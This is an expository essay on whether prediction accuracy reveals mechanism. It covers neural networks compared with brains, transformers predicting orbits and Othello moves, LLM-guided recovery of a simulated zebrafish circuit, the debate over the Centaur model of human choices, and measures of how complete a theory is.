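These results suggest that q is high for the usual tests on brains. When Han and colleagues scored networks of very different designs against recordings from monkeys, the scores were nearly the same in three of the four visual areas, with a standard deviation below 0.03. In the fourth, V1, networks with a first stage built to imitate V1 did clearly better. AlexNet predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights, even though a monkey's visual cortex is not an AlexNet. So the correct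 design would not necessarily score higher than the wrong ones already do.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly and still lack the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each planet moved around its sun according to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force on a planet is

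F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer saw only a sequence of positions and had to predict the next one. On solar systems that were absent from its training data, it explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer a little further to predict forces. If it had been predicting orbits by means of Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. For five different samples of solar systems, the program returned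 five different formulas, all of them wrong. One of them made the force proportional to

cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not mention distance at all, and neither do two of the others.

As a check on the method, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The comparison was not quite equal, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit reveals very little about that mass to the transformer. But a model with all the information except the planet's mass would still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance, so the missing information does not explain why the transformer's formulas were wrong.

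The transformer did not need Newton's law for this task. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' small pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws describe such orbits geometrically, without using the idea of force. A planet's ellipse and its speed along it are enough to predict where it will go next. Nobody can tell from the positions alone whether a predictor uses Kepler's laws, Newton's law or a collection of rules of thumb, which is what Vafa and colleagues think the transformer had learned.

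Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. They trained several types of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. To test whether the networks relied on the state of the board, they gave each possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. They then checked whether games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and a transformer without the initial training on Othello games scored 0.71. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the boards it produced frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. A network can predict legal moves without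 representing features of the board that do not affect them.

Vafa and colleagues connect these results to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict the same data about equally well.

### Changing what the network finds easy to learn

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned about forces, and found that changing three things produced a network that did represent them.

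For the original transformer, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code, which started at random. Neighbouring bins therefore began as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network's codes and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circle in real space appeared as four fuzzy clusters. They argue that a network that cannot measure distance precisely cannot compute gravity. The network must have held the positions in some usable form, since it predicted them so well, but perhaps not in one that made distances easy to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as plain numbers.

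That caused errors to build up when the network predicted many steps ahead. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding a moderate amount of random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to slightly wrong inputs. With this change, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins.

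The network still did not represent forces accurately. The change that made the difference was to shorten its context, the number of earlier positions it could use. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without the last term, the planet would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends its path towards the sun, and the acceleration depends on the force. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the force or something equivalent.

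Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the trained networks by checking whether a weighted sum of a layer's activities matched it. The R² (the share of variance explained) was about 0.999 with a context of two positions and about 0.9 with a context of 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, it was about 0.998 with the long context and 0.9 with the short one. So the same type of network, trained on the same orbits, resembled Newton's method when the context was short and Kepler's when it was long.

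The network with the long context also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise, since an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others. A scientist who picked the best predictor would therefore have chosen the Keplerian network, even though Newton's law generated the orbits.

These results refute the idea that a general-purpose transformer cannot represent forces, but they do not show that a transformer would learn the law of gravity by itself. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they had to know what to look for inside the network. A weighted sum that matches the force shows that the network contains the information. But Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of training the network to predict forces, so they did not show that it would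 use this information on a new problem. Their simulation was also simpler than Vafa and colleagues', since every planet orbited the same sun and the pull on it depended only on its position.

### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a system much more like a brain. When its surroundings appear to move, a young zebrafish turns and swims to keep up, which stops it from drifting in a current. Other researchers had built a simulation of the fish's body and the neural circuit behind this reflex. Lueckmann and colleagues tried to recover the simulated circuit from its activity. The circuit has 36 units: eight early units driven by the eyes, 24 middle units that combine the early units' signals, and four command units that control swimming and turning.

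The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write up to 500 programs in each search, with each new program modifying an earlier one. The more accurately a program predicted the circuit's activity, the more likely it was to be chosen for further changes. The data came from three patterns of visual motion, and the researchers kept a fourth for a final test. One search was free to use any design, while the instructions for the other also described the circuit's wiring.

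| | Best program, free search | Best program, with wiring | Median of top 50, free search | Median of top 50, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Error in connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Error in response to a jolt, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

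Activity ran from 0 to 1, so both of the best programs were almost perfect on familiar patterns. On the new pattern, the best free program's error was about 2,800 times as large. Although it scored best on familiar patterns, it did worse on the new one than at least three quarters of the top 50 programs from its search. The instructions for both searches stated that the test would include new patterns and that a program must capture the causal rules, but the free search could not select programs for capturing those rules because it ranked them by accuracy on familiar patterns.

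Lueckmann and colleagues measured connectivity by calculating how a slight change in each unit would affect every unit at the next step. They compared the result with the same calculation for the true circuit. The free program captured little of the early units' influence on the middle ones, and predicted the middle units from their own past activity, through connections that do not exist in the circuit. This works as long as the visual pattern is familiar, because past activity is then a good indicator of what the eyes are seeing. Giving the search the wiring cut the connectivity error more than 30-fold.

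The wiring given in the instructions accounts for part of that improvement. The instructions specified which visual signal drives each early unit, which early units connect to each middle unit, and that the middle units do not depend on their own past. The table of influences among 36 units has 1,296 entries, and the instructions force 992 of them, about three quarters, to be zero. Those 992 entries include all the false connections between middle units that the free program relied on, so a program that followed the instructions could not have made the free program's main mistake.

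But the instructions did not specify how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and the best program correctly recovered the pattern of both for the connections from early to middle units. Neither the wiring nor the activity alone would have revealed this. The result is encouraging for research on real brains, because anatomists can now trace wiring from electron microscope images but often cannot tell how strong a connection is. However, real recordings are noisy and incomplete, while Lueckmann and colleagues had every unit's activity without noise.

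They also found a case in which the right mechanism predicts badly. They ran the true circuit without its visual input, using only its past activity, and it predicted worse than a rule that assumed activity would stay the same. Without that input, the circuit's activity dies away, whereas in the fish the moving pattern sustains it. If neuroscientists leave out an input that drives the neurons they are studying, as they often must, a correct model could predict worse than an obviously wrong one. In Bayes' theorem, p would then be lower than q, and good prediction would be evidence against a model.

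### Whether hard tasks leave only a few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a reason to be more optimistic, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that can both do a hard task are likely to be alike. Many kinds of network can tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer can recognise thousands of objects in ordinary photographs. If a brain and a network can both do that, they may well do it in similar ways. The no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science is similar. It holds that a theory's success in making difficult predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. In terms of Bayes' theorem, both arguments imply that q is low when the task or prediction is hard enough.

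The principle was informal until Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved versions of it. One of their theorems concerns networks whose units add up their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The response of such a unit has a kink at the point where it starts to rise from zero. Suppose that a linear formula converts the activity of network A into that of network B, both before and after a layer of these units. A linear formula can stretch and mix signals, but it cannot add or remove a kink. Each kink in A that affects the next layer must therefore have a counterpart in B, which means that individual units match, apart from their order and scale. The theorem is

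share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number of units whose kinks any network of that type needs for the task. If a task needs at least 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them must have a match. If an easy task needs only five, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

A second theorem covers earlier layers. If two networks without redundant units match at a late layer, they must also match at the layers before it, with rare exceptions, because any earlier difference would persist through the nonlinear steps to the late layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for sufficiently hard tasks.

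That conclusion depends on two assumptions, which they leave for future work to test. Both systems must be minimal, meaning that they have no redundant units, and learning must not favour the rare networks that are exceptions. They speculate that brains may be minimal because spare neurons would waste energy. The theorems apply to layers of simple artificial units, which are less complicated than real neurons.

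Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how much recurrent networks can differ when they perform a task about equally well. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including remembering the latest signal on each of several channels and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights, stopped when all had reached about the same accuracy, and measured the differences between them. They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output.

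As the tasks got harder, the networks' dynamics (how their activity changed over time) became more alike. The networks also behaved more consistently when the researchers doubled the length of the trials or the delay. But their weights became more different, even after the researchers reordered the units to get the closest match. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, since networks with redundant or unused units can carry out the same computation with different weights. But a mechanism includes the arrangement of a system's parts, and the weights specify how a network's units are connected. The experiment thus supports inferring shared dynamics from shared performance, but undermines inferring shared wiring. In a later summary post, also called *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) compare the networks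 to students who solve the same mathematics problem by completely different approaches.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises the further objection that the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. A task with only two solutions still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the mechanism if the two have little in common. For example, there may be few accurate ways to predict orbits, but fitting an ellipse and calculating a force are very different procedures, and Liu and colleagues obtained something like each of them from the same type of network.

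Convergence between networks can make it harder to identify a mechanism. If training on a hard task leads convolutional networks and transformers to represent images in similar ways, both will predict a brain about equally well, as Han and colleagues found. Neuroscientists could then conclude with some confidence that the brain represents images in roughly that way too, but not that it uses convolution or attention, because either can produce that representation. Task performance is therefore better evidence about what a system represents than about the operations that produce the representation.

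Researchers can test how far a task determines a network's mechanism by training many networks on it and keeping only the features they share. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several different internal structures. One feature, a largely separate group of units for the slow theta rhythm, appeared in most training runs. A modeller who had trained only one network could not have distinguished this feature from the accidental ones.

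### Tests that separate mechanisms

A test can separate two mechanisms only if they would give different results, so researchers have to choose tests with particular rivals in mind.

New kinds of stimuli are the easiest to try. A fourth pattern of motion exposed a flaw in the best free program for the zebrafish, which more data from the first three patterns would not have done. Yamins and Nayebi recommend hard tasks with natural stimuli because these rule out solutions that are too simple. Han and colleagues agree that natural images work better than textures for comparing networks in general, but they also suggest designing critical stimuli that target one specific difference. For instance, an experimenter could test whether a visual area combines information only locally by checking whether widely separated parts of a picture affect each other's responses. The two recommendations are compatible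 because a hard, natural task reduces the number of plausible models, and a simple stimulus can then separate two that remain. Flickering checkerboards, for example, revealed that TRIBE v2 had no map of visual position.

A program can also perform well on a new stimulus without having the right mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues treat good performance as a strong sign of the right mechanism, but their results are mixed. The typical program among the top 50 of the free search had an error of 0.008 on the new stimulus, about a seventeenth of the best program's. Yet its connectivity was nearly as wrong, with an error of 7.58 compared with the best program's 8.33. Programs with roughly the right connectivity had much smaller errors on the new stimulus, around 0.0003, but with a real brain, nobody would know in advance how small the error must be to indicate the right connectivity.

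Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same responses to every stimulus. Lueckmann and colleagues set all the units of the simulated circuit to their maximum. In the true circuit, activity then decayed at a rate that depended on whether the fish was swimming. The program with the wiring closely reproduced this decay, while the best free program produced oscillations that the circuit does not have. The two programs had been almost equally accurate on familiar patterns, but those patterns had never put the circuit into such a state. In an animal, experimenters can silence or stimulate neurons and compare the effects with a model's predictions. To do this, they need to know which part of the model corresponds to the neurons they are changing. Some groups have begun to compare the internal parts of digital twins with the animals' anatomy.

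Testing a model on new tasks can show whether it has learned a general rule or only what its original task required. The orbit transformer failed such a test when it had to predict forces, and so did the Othello networks when they had to label boards. Critics of Centaur, the model of human choices, have also pointed to its failures on new tasks. The Othello networks that relied more on the state of the board also learned other tasks about it better, such as judging which player had more discs. But failure on a new task is not conclusive, because a network may contain the relevant information in a form that a little further training cannot bring out.

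With the invented numbers used earlier, passing one test with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 raises the chance that a model has the right mechanism from 10% to 50%, and passing a second such test would raise it to 90%. The 90% figure holds only if a wrong model that passes the first test is no more likely than other wrong models to pass the second. Testing a model on a new stimulus and then on an intervention comes closer to meeting that condition than testing it on two new stimuli, because a mistake that doesn't affect the model's predictions in one test is more likely to affect them in the other.

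## The dispute over Centaur, a model of human choices

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single black-box model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and other psychologists soon objected. Some objections concern wrong predictions, which a better model could fix, but others would apply even to a model that predicted people perfectly.

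### Training on 160 experiments

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. The New York Times (2025) reports that Binz could not modify earlier language models because their makers kept the code private, but Meta let researchers download and modify Llama.

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote the experiments by hand in plain English, with one transcript for each participant's session. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost eight points, pressed B and won nothing, and so on. They then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they trained the finished model further on these transcripts. They left its original weights unchanged and trained added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to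 predict the participants' choices.

For the main test, they trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and scored it on the other 10%. The score is

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where N is the number of choices and each p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A perfect predictor scores 0, and someone guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which is what a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. The equivalent figure was 56% for the original Llama and 57% for a set of 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each applied to the tasks it suited. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments compared.

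Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks. In the two-step task, participants choose a spaceship, which usually goes to the same planet, and then ask one of two aliens there for treasure. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and another used logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
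|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Varies |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | 1.61 if there were five options |

Replacing the spaceships with magic carpets and adding a third option were modest changes. Psych-101 already contained the two-step task with spaceships, and gambling tasks with two options and more than three. The cognitive model did badly with three options partly because Binz and colleagues took its parameters from the two-option task.

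Logical reasoning was a much bigger change. Fine-tuning clearly improved Llama's predictions of people's answers, but Centaur may still have done no better than chance. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question, and if these questions did too, blind guessing would have scored slightly better than Centaur. In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur again scored better than Llama, although one of the differences was not statistically significant.

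### An uneven comparison

Centaur's input included everything a participant had already done in the experiment, so it could pick up that person's habits. This advantage over the cognitive models had little to do with theories of the mind. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants. A cognitive model of learning could still track which slot machine had paid out, but it could not adjust to how quickly each participant learned. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists typically fit such models to each person separately.

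A check by Binz and colleagues suggests how much Centaur's accuracy depends on seeing a participant's other choices. They estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between rewards at different times. Centaur exceeded the ceiling, which should be impossible. It could do so because the estimate ignored any influence of earlier choices on later ones. When Centaur had to predict each choice without seeing the others, it did only about as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the ceiling.

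Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise attribute much of Centaur's lead to patterns in the order of people's choices. In some tests, Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task. In others, Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

A good predictor should use a person's earlier choices, because people do repeat themselves. But Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is weak evidence that it has learned more about how people respond to particular tasks, which is what those models try to explain.

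### The changed instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered its input in three ways. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. They then measured how well Centaur predicted the choices people had made under the real instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the experiment rather differently, saying that researchers told Centaur to choose option A and it went on choosing the correct answers.

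| What Centaur received | Result against the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| The record of the session, without instructions | Better on all four tasks |
| The record, with the false instruction to answer J | Better on all four tasks |
| Only the list of choices | Significantly better on two of the four |

If Centaur had followed the false instruction, it would have predicted J every time and scored badly. Liu and Ding conclude that the model does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must have used some of what Liu and Ding removed.

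The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the record still showed which keys the participant had actually pressed. A careful human reader who saw someone pressing other keys would also expect that person to keep ignoring the instruction. Binz and colleagues had also trained Centaur to predict participants, not to take part itself. The test with only the list of choices is stronger evidence, because nobody could work out the task from that list. Its result supports Xie and Zhu's explanation that much of Centaur's success comes from the order of the choices.

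Ding describes the problem as overfitting. Centaur did well on new participants, but Ding argues that a shortcut can work for them too, since people in the same experiment produce the same patterns. Centaur's results on the altered tasks are harder to explain this way, and Live Science notes that Liu and Ding did not address them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study had not refuted the wider research programme but had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's makers had not responded to Live Science's request for comment when it published.

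### A memory for 256 digits

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that Binz and colleagues never tested Centaur severely. Predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments is not a severe test, because a wrong model could easily pass it.

Bowers and colleagues therefore changed the conditions. In a digit-span test, people try to repeat a list of digits and usually manage about seven. Centaur had predicted human performance on this task better than the cognitive model did. But with longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, as Bowers (2025) reported on social media. In a reaction-time task, it could give accurate responses in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do.

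*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) helps explain both results. Everything in a language model's input stays available to it, so Centaur has a nearly unlimited working memory. Its response times are just numbers it writes as part of its answer, unrelated to how long it takes to respond.

Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language, which includes this one, although lists of 256 digits are much longer than those in ordinary digit-span experiments and any model can fail on unusual material. Modellers could probably correct the mistake. They could train Centaur on records of people failing to remember long lists, which would teach it how people behave when their memory runs out. Alternatively, they could give it a limited memory of its own by hiding the earlier digits as the list goes on.

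### Standing in for participants

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. For this, Centaur would have to generate whole sessions as well as predict single choices. When it predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's actual earlier choices. When it simulates a whole session, the only earlier choices in its input are its own, and nobody corrects its errors.

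The difference can be large. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, choosing the first machine 55 times and then, because it has stopped paying, the second 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule played the game, it would choose the same machine all 100 times.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this, in which one machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 trials and 20% after that. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the other machine, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama, which predicted choices less accurately, switched more like a person. For this task they compared the models with a simple learning model, not with people, but people do switch within several trials.

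Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, in which players first try two slot machines as instructed and then make either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they find out. In these tests, Centaur showed no such effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on this task, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Different patterns of choice can earn the same number of points, but the two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile. Binz advised Namazova and colleagues on using and evaluating the model, so simple misuse is unlikely to explain the difference.

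Their last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the test. When Centaur itself played, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

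Orr and colleagues raise a different doubt about using Centaur as a participant. Many of the original participants looked at pictures or colours and responded under time pressure, whereas Centaur reads a description of what they saw and did. Nobody knows whether people would behave the same way with only the written version, because Binz and colleagues have not tested it on people. They accept that working in text excludes many experiments and hope to add other kinds of material.

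### Behaviour without cognition

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) set out to show that a good score need not mean Centaur makes choices in something like the way people do. They gave five ordinary language models, none fine-tuned on Psych-101, a file about the rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 at predicting 300 human choices, not far from Centaur's 0.51.

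This comparison does not show that untuned models can match Centaur on equal terms. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the models' probabilities from 150 answers to each question, and they warn against treating the scores as strictly comparable. The file also contained information about the reward on the current trial, which participants learn only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, hardly better than guessing.

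They also rated Centaur's cognitive plausibility at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating was low mainly because of Centaur's structure. They listed four features that people are thought to need or have in the two-step task, and credited Centaur with only one, the ability to keep earlier events available. Planning in this task would mean combining the chance of reaching each planet with the value of what is there. They did not credit Centaur with planning because the network has no explicit step for this. But networks can learn calculations that nobody built into them, as some of the orbit-predicting networks did with forces. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal activity to find out whether it plans.

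Binz and colleagues did examine Centaur's internal activity, to a limited extent. It predicted fMRI recordings of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. For people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation was only 0.007. Orr and colleagues reply that a brain and a model doing the same task must both carry information about it, so a regression can pick up this shared information even if the two process it in completely different ways.

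Orr and colleagues' main objection is that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur's design rules out neither, and its makers could probably have trained it just as well on records of imaginary people who behaved in these ways. If it had predicted badly, nobody would have known whether the data, the training method or the network was at fault, and the failure would not have counted against any idea about the mind. Orr and colleagues therefore call it "not even wrong", a phrase they take from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

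Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human behaviour better than artificial behaviour. In one experiment, participants had to guess the moves of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the people's moves and 35% of the agent's, which is similar to how human participants do. This result applies only to Centaur as trained, so it does not answer Orr and colleagues' complaint that the same method could have produced a model with the opposite tendency.

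Binz and colleagues offer a more promising reply when they suggest that researchers train networks of several designs on Psych-101 from scratch. If networks with one kind of memory predicted people much better than networks with another, the result would be evidence for or against a specific idea about human memory. It might not be decisive, since very different networks predicted monkeys' neurons almost equally well, but the idea behind the less accurate networks would at least have failed a test.

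Some researchers are more hopeful. In Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Katherine Storrs said that the paper made some unjustified sweeping claims but the work might prove useful in the long run. Bowers and colleagues and Orr and colleagues both praise Psych-101 as a resource for other scientists.

### AlphaFold and the value of a perfect Centaur

If a later version of Centaur had none of these faults, it would forget digits as people do, switch slot machines when people would, and predict human choices as accurately as their randomness allows, even in new experiments. The objections about shortcuts, memory and card sorting would no longer apply, but Bowers and colleagues would still ask what theoretical insight anyone had gained, and Orr and colleagues would still ask for a mechanism. A psychologist could use the model to find out how many digits people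 would recall in almost any conditions, but not why they usually stop at about seven. Predictions can help people build a theory, as Binz and colleagues showed by using Centaur to improve a simple account of how people choose between products, but the explanation then comes from the theory.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the model, as AlphaFold shows. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the sequence. Namazova and colleagues point out that it does this without modelling the physical process of folding, yet it has been useful enough for two of its creators to share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists use its predictions to study what proteins do and how drugs might act on them.

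For most of this work, biologists need the shape itself, so the missing account of folding hardly matters. The shape is also part of how a protein does its job. To explain how an ion channel lets potassium through a membrane, a biologist has to know how the channel's parts are arranged, and an accurate prediction of the arrangement helps however it was made. AlphaFold can therefore help explain how proteins work without explaining how they fold. Biologists who study folding itself still have to discover the steps between the starting chain and the final shape, such as the order in which parts of the chain come together.

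Psychologists who want a theory of choice are like the biologist who studies folding. They already know what people chose, and they want to know how people made those choices. Even perfect predictions would leave that question open, so the objection of Bowers and colleagues is serious for them.

Other people mainly need to know what someone will do. A researcher planning an experiment may want to estimate how many participants it needs, and a government may want to know how people will respond to advice during a disaster. Orr and colleagues recommend developing Centaur for practical uses like these, where mistakes would do little harm or conditions are stable. For these uses, the lack of an explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions.

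A known mechanism can be a good reason to trust a prediction about untested conditions. A psychologist who knows that short-term memory holds only a few items can predict, without running the experiment, that an ordinary person will not repeat 256 digits after one look. Psych-101 included digit-span tests, but Centaur still got this wrong.

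## Using an opaque predictor to find what a theory misses

Centaur's critics asked what theoretical insight anyone had gained from it. One answer is that psychologists can use an accurate predictor to check their own theories, even without knowing how it works. They can compare its overall score with a theory's to estimate how much predictable behaviour the theory misses, and examine its individual predictions for signs of where the theory goes wrong.

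### Completeness

A theory's error is hard to interpret alone, because some behaviour is too random for any theory to predict. Someone who correctly predicts the direction of a share price 55% of the time is doing very well, but an astronomer with the same record on the movements of a planet would be doing terribly. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, therefore proposed measuring a theory's completeness, the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that it captures:

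completeness = (baseline error − theory error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing. The best achievable error is the error that would remain after making the best possible use of the available information, so it is much like a noise ceiling. Researchers don't know it in advance, but they can estimate it with an opaque predictor, because the formula uses only the predictor's error.

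In an invented example, guessing gives an error of 0.250, a theory gives 0.235, and the best network anyone has trained gives 0.150. The network shows that 0.100 of the guessing error can be removed. The theory removes 0.015, so it is 15% complete. Measured against perfect prediction, which would remove all 0.250, it would seem only 6% complete.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to theories of how people perceive randomness. They asked several hundred people online to make up sequences of eight coin flips that would pass for real ones. After dropping participants who kept repeating themselves, they had 21,975 sequences. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, which is possible because people switch between heads and tails slightly too often and avoid long runs. Guessing had an error of 0.250, and the best achievable error was about 0.243. Two leading theories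 had an error of about 0.249, only slightly better than guessing, but this was roughly 15% of the possible improvement over guessing.

The estimate of the best achievable error came from a table that listed how often people wrote heads after each of the 128 possible openings of seven flips. With about 170 sequences per opening, these frequencies were fairly reliable. Kleinberg and colleagues then gave standard machine-learning methods features that earlier researchers had suggested, and the methods came close to the table's accuracy. Even with only a few of the features, the methods kept much of their advantage over the theories. Researchers apparently had roughly the right features already but had not combined them well.

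Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, found that a much smaller table captured 59% of the predictable variation. It had eight rows, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips. The theories' incompleteness was therefore not due to the pattern being too complicated for people to state.

They also measured theories of how people value lotteries and play unfamiliar games. In the lottery experiment, 179 students named the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory holds that people multiply the subjective value of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, also allows them to distort the probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In the games, two players each chose one of three actions without knowing the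 other's choice. The theory tested on the games assumes that players differ in how many steps of reasoning they do. In these games, it always predicted the action with the highest average payoff against someone who chooses at random.

| Behaviour | Theory | Baseline error | Theory error | Table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making up coin flips | Better of the two theories | 0.2500 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
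| Valuing lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games in general | Steps of reasoning | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games in which the predicted action has a clear advantage | Steps of reasoning | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The fourth row excludes games in which one action is worse than another whatever the opponent does. In another set of games, the theory's error was lower (0.44), but the theory was no more complete (67%), because those games were also easier to predict.

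These figures show that the theory of coin flips could be improved a lot, so psychologists should look for more patterns in the flips. There is almost nothing left to find in the lotteries' prizes and probabilities, so better predictions will require other information, such as how people differ. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five other lotteries and fitted prospect theory to each group, the theory's error was about 57.

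The 95% figure is for prospect theory on these lotteries, each of which had only two possible prizes. It may also be partly due to the theory's flexibility, since prospect theory has four adjustable numbers and Fudenberg and colleagues chose them to fit the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used data from the same experiment but took the adjustable numbers from earlier research. Prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness. Expected utility kept 85%, though its completeness was much lower to begin with. A third theory, in which people especially dislike disappointing outcomes, kept only 3%, so nearly all its success had come from fitting its numbers to the data.

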